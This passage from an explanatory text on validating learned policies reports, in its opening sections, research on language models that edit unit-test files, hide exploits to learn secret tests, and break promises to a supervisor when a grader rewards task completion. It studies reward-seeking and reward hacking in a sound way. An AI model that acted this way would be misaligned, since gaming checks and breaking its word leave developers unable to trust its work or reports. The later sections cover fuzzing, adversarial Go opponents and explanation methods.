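Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes an answer, and a grader, often a program, scores it. For programming tasks, the grader usually runs unit tests, which check whether the code produces the right output for particular inputs. Code that passes these tests earns the reward even if it doesn't work as the developers intended.

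Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on tasks of this kind. Both learned to edit the files that contained the tests, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026). Redwood's training rewarded any accepted solution, however the model had reached it. The result shows that models can learn to edit tests under such a reward, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

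The same paper cites a case in a commercial model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

If a model edits a test, the change is visible in the files. But a model can also learn to aim at the grader's approval in general, which usually leaves no such evidence because the grader mostly approves of what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and define it by how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that the model both acts on and can repeat. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, since a model that has learned to skip every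 difficult test may do so out of habit, without representing a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. A copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training answered 4.

Reward-seeking resembles the CoinRun problem, except that the "right-hand end of the level" is now the grade itself, and training always rewards going there. Højmark and colleagues therefore needed a situation in which the grader and the developers want different things. They could have described one in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the description, or may recognise it as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. They instead changed what the model had learned about its grader. The procedure has four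 steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that describe a fictional world. In this world, the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the developer's leadership or the users, prefers the opposite.
2. A second set of documents reverses the two preferences.
3. The researchers take two copies of the model under study and train each on one set. The documents describe what the parties reward and never how AI models respond, so that the copies cannot simply imitate a described response.
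4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each does what its grader supposedly prefers.

If f is a feature of the model's output, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants its opposite − rate of f when G wants the opposite and D wants f

A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues needed the opposing party because, in early trials, models that knew only one party's preference assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model told that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please the user.

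They applied the method to checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it cannot complete the work without it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9 per cent of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

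The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Most of the effect therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped the behaviour. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on its prediction of what the grader would check.

The same trend appeared with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets.

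To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to that model's weak training. Redwood's test-editing models gave a more independent check. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

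These results make a good case that training pushed this model towards its grader. However, they come from a single training run, before safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves. The pseudonymous blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. The missing effect may mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up didn't suit it.

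### How unrewarded behaviour spreads

No developer rewards reward-seeking as such, and no one rewarded the CoinRun agents for running right. Training can nevertheless make a behaviour more common merely because it tends to occur together with reward. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this effect. In a simplified form for reinforcement learning, it is

change in the average of z = η × Cov(z, r)

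Here z is 1 if a rollout shows the trait and 0 otherwise, r is the reward, and η is the size of the training step. The covariance Cov(z, r) is positive when rollouts with the trait receive a higher average reward than rollouts without it.

Suppose that prey keep to the edge in half of their rollouts, and that those rollouts earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. The covariance between keeping to the edge and reward is then 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a step with η = 1 raises the share of rollouts at the edge from 50 to 55 per cent. The increase is the same whether keeping to the edge protects the prey or more points happened to land there.

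*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a small artificial policy to test whether training can spread a trait that the reward does not measure. The reward depends only on the hidden quality of each action, and the trait is correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. The trait could not spread if none of the available actions showed it.

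Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure such pressures in real training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace the largely verbal arguments about why misaligned behaviour appears, so that developers can address its cause. This would be more useful for validation than a final score, because a modeller could see a trait spreading during training. But someone must first name the trait and find a way to detect it in a rollout, so a modeller who has not thought of "runs right" will not measure it.

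Running right leads to reward only in levels with the coin at the right end, whereas attending to the grader can lead to reward in every task that has one. The post *Physics of RL* explores this difference with a mathematical toy model and proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. In the toy model, if the tasks are varied enough, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even when it is very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis, but it would fit the rising gap in the o3 run.

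### How far better rewards help

A modeller who finds agents punching monkeys in Kangaroo can change the reward. Delfosse and colleagues let an expert add weighted terms, such as a penalty for the distance between two objects, and remove information that the agent should not use. With this guidance, their agents reached a completion score of 100 per cent on the game's intended goal. But the expert has to notice the problem and know what to reward instead.

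It can be awkward to correct a reward by changing one number, such as the penalty c that the prey receive for each capture, which Olmez and colleagues set at 1. On their averages, the inexperienced prey score 1,375.6 − 102.1c, and the prey with the shorter training score 262.8 − 55.5c. The inexperienced prey have the highest score until c reaches about 24. The prey that trained with the predator for a million steps do not have the highest score at any value of c.

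At c = 24, though, all three groups score below −1,000, while a prey agent that hid for the whole run and collected nothing would score zero. Prey trained with a penalty large enough to make evasion matter might therefore learn to stop foraging. Retraining with a new penalty would change the prey's behaviour and so the exact scores, but the modeller would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a death.

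Modellers can avoid setting such prices by learning the reward from people. In the usual method, people watch pairs of recordings and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each recording a value R so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A's value is 1 higher than B's, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The agent then trains on these values. People would presumably prefer a recording in which the kangaroo reaches her joey to one in which she keeps punching monkeys, so the method can capture a goal that nobody has managed to write down.

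An agent can also exploit a reward model trained on human judgments, because the model learns only what people can see and judge. In OpenAI's early work on this method, published in 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

Learning the reward from people also would not correct the original CoinRun agents. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has learned to reach the end produce the same recordings. People have no basis for preferring either, and even a perfect reward model would give both the same value. The remedy is to vary the levels, as the maze experiment did, rather than change the reward.

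For language models, developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI chose traits such as truthfulness, sensitivity to risk and corrigibility (accepting correction by people), and built realistic conversations in health, law, engineering and other fields to train and measure them. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that this broadly improved results on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Samyani and Jozdien replicated the result on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The benefits carried over to fields that the training had not covered, and the model better resisted prompts meant to push it into a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the replication's training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

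This is encouraging evidence that a better reward can improve behaviour beyond the situations the reward covers, but it is weaker evidence about why the behaviour improved. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may also do well on alignment tests, since it aims at whatever the test's grader approves of. They do not expect wider training to solve the problem, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will also earn high rewards in each new situation. If *Physics of RL* is right about variety, the remedy that works for the CoinRun agents could make a language model more likely to seek its grader's approval.

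## Testing a policy by running it

The most direct check on a learned policy is to run it many times and count how often it fails. The modeller need not look inside the network, and the method also works for rule sets. If no failures occur, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and on two assumptions that learned agents often violate.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a modeller starts the prey 3,000 times from fresh random positions, looking for one particular failure, such as a prey agent that gets stuck against a barrier, and never sees it. If the failure occurs in a share p of all rollouts, the probability of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

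(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes 3,000 rollouts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A policy that fails more often than this would pass the test less than one time in 20. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads invoices and bank statements, and gives the exact requirement as about 2,995 error-free cases.

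Olmez and colleagues ran each test condition 50 times. If none of those runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8 per cent, so a failure that never appeared could still occur in one run out of 20. After one failure in n runs, the bound is about 4.7/n, and the modeller needs about 4,700 runs to support the claim that the failure rate is no more than 0.1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent and that failures are as common in use as in the test.

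Steps within a rollout are not independent, because each action leads to the next situation. A rollout of 1,000 steps therefore counts as one test. Rollouts can also depend on each other. If the modeller runs the prey 100 times in each of 30 barrier layouts, and the failure depends only on the layout, the 3,000 runs contain 30 independent tests and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. The study of document reading describes the same problem with invoices that share one supplier's template. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate reliability when test results may be correlated, but the tester has to make assumptions about the correlation.

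The way a policy is chosen can also make its test results misleading. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may already have adjusted a system so that it passes the test. Suppose a modeller trains 20 networks with different random seeds and keeps one that completes 3,000 rollouts without a failure. If each network fails in 0.1 per cent of rollouts, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64 per cent.

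The second assumption matters more for the prey. Suppose the predator patrols the edge of the surface in one in 10,000 test rollouts, and prey that have learned to avoid the centre always fail when it does. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 test rollouts will show no failures. If the predator patrols the edge in a tenth of rollouts once the model is in use, the prey will fail in a tenth of them, a hundred times the bound.

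Agent-based modellers often build a simulation to see what happens when conditions change. Even when the modeller changes nothing, the agents' own actions can change the situations they face later. Test rollouts usually start afresh and stop after a fixed time, so they can miss arrangements that the agents drift into only during a long simulation, such as all the prey crowding along one edge.

The predator's rule to chase the nearest prey in view still applies when the barrier layout changes. The modeller knows the predator will attempt the chase and needs tests only to learn whether it succeeds. The prey follows a learned policy, so the modeller has to run it in the new layout to find out even what the prey will attempt.

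### Searching for failures

Plain sampling wastes most of its runs on situations that the policy handles well. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) shows that a tester needs about 458 runs to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing a bug that appears in 1 per cent of runs. If a targeted test makes the bug appear in 30 per cent of runs, 13 runs give the same chance.

Fuzzing, a technique from software security, finds such tests by making random changes to inputs and keeping the promising ones. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to policies. Their program changes only the starting situation, since altering a later one could produce a sequence that cannot happen. It works as follows:

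1. Draw a set of starting situations at random and run the policy from each.
2. Run each again with a small random change, and record how much the total reward differs. A large difference suggests that the policy is fragile there.
3. Pick a starting situation, favouring the fragile ones, change it slightly and run the policy.
4. If the run ends in a crash, save the starting situation as a failure.
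5. If it doesn't, keep the changed situation for further changes when it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states. Then return to step 3.

One of the policies was a prize-winning agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive in the traffic simulator CARLA. Two hours of random sampling produced one crash. In the next 12 hours, MDPFuzz tried about 3,500 altered starting situations and found an average of 162 crashes. Pang and colleagues made sure that a perfect driver could avoid crashing from every start. In one case, the agent accelerated from a standstill straight into a fence.

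The search is designed to return to places where the agent does badly, so these 162 crashes do not show that the agent crashes in 5 per cent of its journeys. Many of the crashes may also be variants of one fault.

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the program. In a game where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored the final situation of each run instead of the starting one, so later tests began when the game was nearly over. Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and compared it with a simpler fuzzer that looks only for lower rewards, not for unfamiliar sequences. The simpler fuzzer found more failures in three of the four tasks.

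They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, using 5,000 tests per method. Both did better than random testing on six of the tasks. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full MDPFuzz, and found 175 per cent more on an aircraft collision avoidance system. In most tasks, the full version spent more time measuring unfamiliarity than running the policy. The results therefore support fuzzing, but not the unfamiliarity measure that was supposed to distinguish MDPFuzz.

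On the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, neither fuzzer did better than random testing. The policy failed in only about 0.5 per cent of cases. In two other tasks, random testing seemed to find a wider variety of failures, while the fuzzers kept returning to a few clusters.

A search for any failure at all can turn up cases that nobody could prevent. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out. Their method therefore looks for the most likely way to fail. It needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's move. The probability of a whole sequence of disturbances is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

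log P = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

This sum has the same form as a return, so reinforcement learning can maximise it. The tester is a learning agent that chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of their probability, and it receives a very large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Suppose one violent gust with probability 0.0001 would cause an aircraft to fail, and so would three moderate gusts with probability 0.1 each. The three gusts have a joint probability of 0.001, which is ten times higher, so a well-trained tester will report them first.

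Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), they counted it as a failure when two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator was too complicated to control in detail, so the tester chose the seeds of its random-number generators. A second version of the method ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was to replace, to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

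Because the tester learns by trial and error, it may miss a failure that exists, so finding none is weak evidence that the policy is safe. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches also tend to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored. Lee and colleagues note that only methods that cover the whole model can prove that no failure exists, and those have difficulty with large systems.

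*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating the probability of failure as a task separate from finding failures, and an important one for certification. Importance sampling connects the two. The tester makes dangerous disturbances more common than they really are, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of P(run) / Q(run)

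Each failure in the test is weighted by the probability of that run in reality divided by its probability in the test. Suppose strong gusts occur in 0.2 per cent of real flights and 20 per cent of test flights, and that 50 of 1,000 test flights fail, all in strong gusts. Each failure then has a weight of 0.2 / 20, or 0.01, and the estimated real failure rate is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.05 per cent. A test of 1,000 flights with gusts as frequent as in reality would probably have seen no failures. However, any error in the 0.2 per cent figure carries over into the estimate.

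*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now presents methods for finding failures and estimating their probability within one framework. Several of these methods existed before Olmez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no systematic ones were available, so their statement was too broad. It is more accurate for their own aim of finding out what the prey had learned, because a search for failures requires a definition of failure, and they had none.

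### Trained opponents

In games and other competitive settings, a tester can train an opponent to exploit the policy. The best-known case involves KataGo, which in 2022 was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained the opponent only on its own moves. When the opponent looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

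The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new opponent. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. The new opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

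Both opponents were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to defeat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness, because such opponents rarely steer the game towards these rings. The second assumption behind the 3/n bound fails worst when someone chooses situations to make the policy fail, as happened here.

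Repairing the fault proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained opponents:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The improved program no longer lost to the original opponent. A new one still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
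- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained one won 81 per cent at 512 positions, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, though only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- They replaced the type of network, in case the old one was to blame. The new program, which played at the level of top professionals, lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

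*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two network types is much less vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues say it is still somewhat vulnerable. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The defended programs are a problem for validators because they passed the test that had exposed the fault but still had much the same fault. A beginner who has seen the ring attack once can learn to avoid its variants, but the networks had to learn to avoid them almost one by one.

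The same problem occurs with simpler agents. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of the actions available to game-playing agents, including agents that store what they have learned in a table. In one family of poker games, the adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective when it had 5,531. Testing with random disturbances can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is, apparently more so in larger games. Training an adversary takes a lot of computation, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for damaging game situations without training one.

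The prey have only faced a predator that follows two fixed rules. A modeller could freeze the prey's network and train a predator against it. If the prey have learned to stay away from the centre, the predator would probably learn to hunt along the edge, and its success would reveal this habit, which Olmez and colleagues had to look for in recordings.

### Gimitest

Each of these methods used to come with its own code for each environment. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that lets testers apply different methods through the same interface. Mazouni and Gotlieb had already used it for one of the seven tasks in their replication. The tool wraps two functions that most reinforcement learning environments share. "Reset" begins a new run, and "step" carries out an action and returns the next observation and reward. Testers can insert instructions before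 and after each call. For example, a fuzzer can set the starting situation at a reset, and an adversary can falsify a sensor reading after a step. The tool can also record everything that happens and handle environments with several agents.

Gross and colleagues compared three ways of searching for failures on the spacecraft task, varying only the initial push on the craft. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the starts with the lowest rewards, and a fuzzer each found particular clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. In Connect Four, they tested a trained second player by placing the first player's opening disc in each of the seven columns in turn. The trained player won every game for four of the columns and lost every game for the other three.

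Gimitest makes such tests easier to repeat, but their results are no easier to interpret, and the tester still has to supply the method and define failure. It cannot yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues have not studied its use with separate simulators such as CARLA. A simulation without reset and step functions would need them before a tester could use Gimitest with it.

### Making the task easier

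A policy that fails in a harder situation may lack the skill for it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made the task easier. Their collection of altered Atari games, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while it runs. In the altered Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. In Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

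The researchers tested agents from several algorithms on 17 games and about 30 altered versions of them. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. Every type of agent did clearly worse on the altered games overall. IMPALA was the most robust of the algorithms that learn directly from the screen, but its agents still lost more than half of their performance in ten of 15 selected games with one alteration each. Agents trained with the other screen-based algorithms lost even more.

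Delfosse and colleagues designed object-based agents that choose actions using concepts such as the distance between two objects. These agents lost about 20 per cent overall. Colour changes hardly affected object-based agents, because they receive a list of objects instead of the picture. Changes to how a game works still caused large drops in most cases, so readable inputs remove only some shortcuts.

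For comparison, 128 people took part in an online study (the results section gives 134). Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. From the original to the altered version, scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration was a new maze, though still by much less than the agents' scores did.

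This is strong evidence that the agents relied on features of the original games that a player does not need. An agent that avoids cars because it understands the danger should have no trouble when the cars stop moving. But the drops do not show which features the agents relied on. Finding them takes further work, as with the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison with people shows that such alterations exist in many games, but not how common they are. People may also have improved partly through practice, since they all played the altered game last. IMPALA's agents still scored above expert human players on average in the altered games. The paper's title is much broader than its evidence, which concerns agents trained from scratch on single Atari games and does not extend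 to current AI in general.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether a result is correct. MDPFuzz counts a collision as a failure for cars and aircraft, and a fall as a failure for a walking robot. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to define failure case by case.

In a closed loop, single actions are a poor guide to how well a policy performs. Pang and colleagues forced the driving agent in CARLA to steer hard left or right at randomly chosen moments. Changing 1 per cent of its decisions caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and changing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5 per cent of runs. The agent usually recovered, so a test that flagged every action a good agent would not have taken would raise many false alarms.

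The outcome is hardly clearer for the prey. A capture can't count as a failure in itself, because the prey with the shorter training were captured 55 times per run and some captures may have been unavoidable. "The prey uses barriers to hide" is closer to the intention, but a program cannot check it until someone specifies how soon the prey must get behind a barrier, how far away the barrier may be, and whether escaping across open ground counts as a failure. The modeller still has to write a condition, but it describes the result and leaves the agent to choose the actions.

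Metamorphic testing gets round part of the problem. The tester doesn't specify the right result for any one case, only how the results of two related cases should compare:

if r_in(x, y) holds, then r_out(P(x), P(y)) must hold

Here x and y are two starting situations, and P(x) and P(y) are the results of running the policy from each. r_in is the relation between the situations, and r_out is the relation required between the results. Gross and colleagues applied this to Cart Pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright. If the policy succeeds from one start, it should also succeed when the pole starts closer to vertical. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from the harder start but failed from the easier one. HackAtari uses the same idea on whole games and includes a human study to check whether the altered games really are easier.

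For the prey, a relation might be that a predator which starts farther away should not catch them sooner. Chance affects each run, so the modeller would have to compare averages over many runs. The relation could also be mistaken, because a distant predator may be out of sight, and a sensible prey agent would then go out to forage and might meet it in the open. A prey agent that ignores predators altogether could still satisfy the relation, because a distant predator takes longer to arrive. A violation can reveal a fault, but a policy can satisfy every relation the modeller thought of and still not do what they wanted.

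### Measuring coverage

Programmers can use a tool to measure how much of ordinary code their tests have run and to list the lines the tests never reach. Two tests, one with prey in view and one without, cover both branches of the predator's repaired rule.

The same measure is useless for a network, because the program carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the prey observes, so a single step runs every line. Researchers have instead proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of units that the tests have activated. But a few runs might activate each of the prey's 256 units at least once and still leave almost all combinations of units untested. Pang and colleagues add that neuron coverage treats each input separately, whereas a policy's failures develop over a sequence of states of any length.

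They measured coverage over sequences. MDPFuzz estimates from earlier runs how common each state is, p(sₜ), and how common each pair of successive states is, p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁). The familiarity of a new run is then

d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

A low d means the run went somewhere new. In the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, this definition did not lead to more failures. They tried three thresholds for what counts as new and 20 combinations of the other settings, and none was clearly best. Most values of d were either close to zero or practically infinite, probably because d is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 to about 10³⁰.

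No coverage measure for policies is as widely accepted as line coverage is for code, so a tester who has found no failures cannot say how much is left to test. The spacecraft task is an exception. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the landscape and varied only the horizontal and vertical push, so they could run the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and map its failures. A starting situation in CARLA has 406 numbers, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 10¹²² runs.

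## Explaining a policy from recordings, importance maps and its internals

A modeller who knew why a policy acts as it does could predict its behaviour in untested situations. Researchers look for explanations in recordings of the agent, in maps of the inputs that affect its actions, and in the signals inside its network. A plausible explanation can still be wrong, so someone has to check it by changing a supposed cause and seeing whether the policy responds as predicted.

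### Watching recordings

Olmez and colleagues studied individual prey in six steps:

1. Record a run from start to finish.
2. Play it back and note which training set-up it belongs to.
3. Follow the predator to see whether it meets a prey agent. If there is no predator, watch only the prey.
4. Pause at each encounter and go through it frame by frame.
5. Note what the prey agent does until it has moved away and gone back to foraging.
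6. Inspect these frames closely, and compare the behaviour with the scores and movement patterns from the same experiment to interpret it.

Olmez and colleagues named several behaviours in this way. In the recording labelled "hiding", a prey agent detects the predator, moves to the far side of the nearest barrier and stays there with its back to it. In one of the "evading" recordings, a prey agent gets past the approaching predator by keeping a barrier between them. "Circling" appeared only in prey that had trained without a predator and then met one. These prey moved in circles until they came close to a positive point, then went to collect it. In another recording, two prey agents moved in opposite directions as the predator approached. This looks like cooperation, but Olmez and colleagues say it may be a coincidence.

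Olmez and colleagues infer from prey hiding behind barriers that the prey have learned that the predator cannot see through them. But a prey agent that runs directly away from the predator will sometimes end up behind a barrier too. Their training settings also switch off the network's memory. Unless the sensor readings include earlier moments, a prey agent that has lost sight of the predator has no record of it, and nothing to keep it in its hiding place. Olmez and colleagues give one or two examples of each behaviour and don't report how often it occurred. They also expected to find particular behaviours, and their procedure does not include a second observer who labels the frames without knowing what they expected.

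A modeller could test the explanation by rerunning the same encounter with the barrier moved. A prey agent that hides should head for the barrier's new position, while one that only runs away should take much the same path as before. The modeller could also compare these prey with those trained without a predator, which had no reason to learn to hide. If both groups get behind a barrier equally often after the predator comes into view, the recordings are no evidence of learned hiding.

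Olmez and colleagues consider the procedure slow and perhaps unsuitable for more complex models, and it is demanding even for theirs. The prey that trained with the predator for a million steps were captured about 3,600 times over fifty runs, and a complete review would also have to cover the encounters they escaped.

### Selecting moments to watch

A program can choose which moments people watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe one that measures the importance of a state as

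I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the Q-values are the agent's own estimates of the return from each available action. A state is important if the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return. In their experiments, the program ran the agent 50 times and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps to provide context. Such clips can all show much the same scene, so a second version compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replaces that clip only if the new moment is more important.

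Amir and Amir showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents that differed in ability and asked them to choose one to play for them. People chose the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the beginning of the agent's play. The second version of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether viewers could also work out an agent's strategy. They trained three agents on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards: the normal points, a reward only for eating power pills, and the normal points with a penalty of 100 for being eaten by a ghost. Because they had chosen the rewards, they could write down in advance what a correct description of each strategy should contain. The 133 participants were better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent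 if they saw summaries from the second version of HIGHLIGHTS instead of randomly chosen moments.

These studies are good evidence that well-chosen clips help people understand an agent. For validation, however, the formula has a serious weakness, because it relies on the agent's own estimates. The small table of invented values for a simplified prey agent illustrates the problem:

| Predator in view | Barrier nearby | Highest value | Lowest value | Importance |
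|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| No | Yes | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Yes | No | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The agent's fault is in the last row, where it keeps foraging although it could hide. This state has the lowest importance, so it would be the last to enter a summary. An agent that has not learned that a situation is dangerous may give all its actions there similar values, and the program will then leave out the moments a validator most needs to see. PPO, the algorithm that trained the real prey, does not estimate a separate value for each action, so a modeller would first have to obtain these estimates another way.

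Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents may agree in the states that both rate as most important and still differ greatly in ability. Its method therefore selects states where the agents would act differently.

Viewers also have to guess what the agent does in the states the summary leaves out. Someone who sees a prey agent move behind a barrier might expect the same movement wherever the surroundings look similar. Someone else might infer that the agent is avoiding the predator and predict its actions from that goal. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people extrapolate in different ways in different contexts, and that a summary can work better if the program that builds it assumes the way its viewers extrapolate.

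Most of this research concerns one agent at a time, but an agent-based model contains many. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks. In a 20-person study, participants answered questions about coordination better with these summaries than with a separate diagram for each agent. The result is encouraging for small teams, but explaining a simulated population of thousands is a much larger problem.

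### Importance maps

Recordings show what an agent does but not which parts of its input it relies on. An importance map, also known as a saliency map, marks the parts that affect its choice of action. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small spot of the screen at a time:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

S = ½ × Σ (z − z′)²

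I is the original picture, B is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, so the altered picture I′ differs from the original only near that spot. The network gives an action the score z before the change and z′ after it, and the sum runs over all actions.

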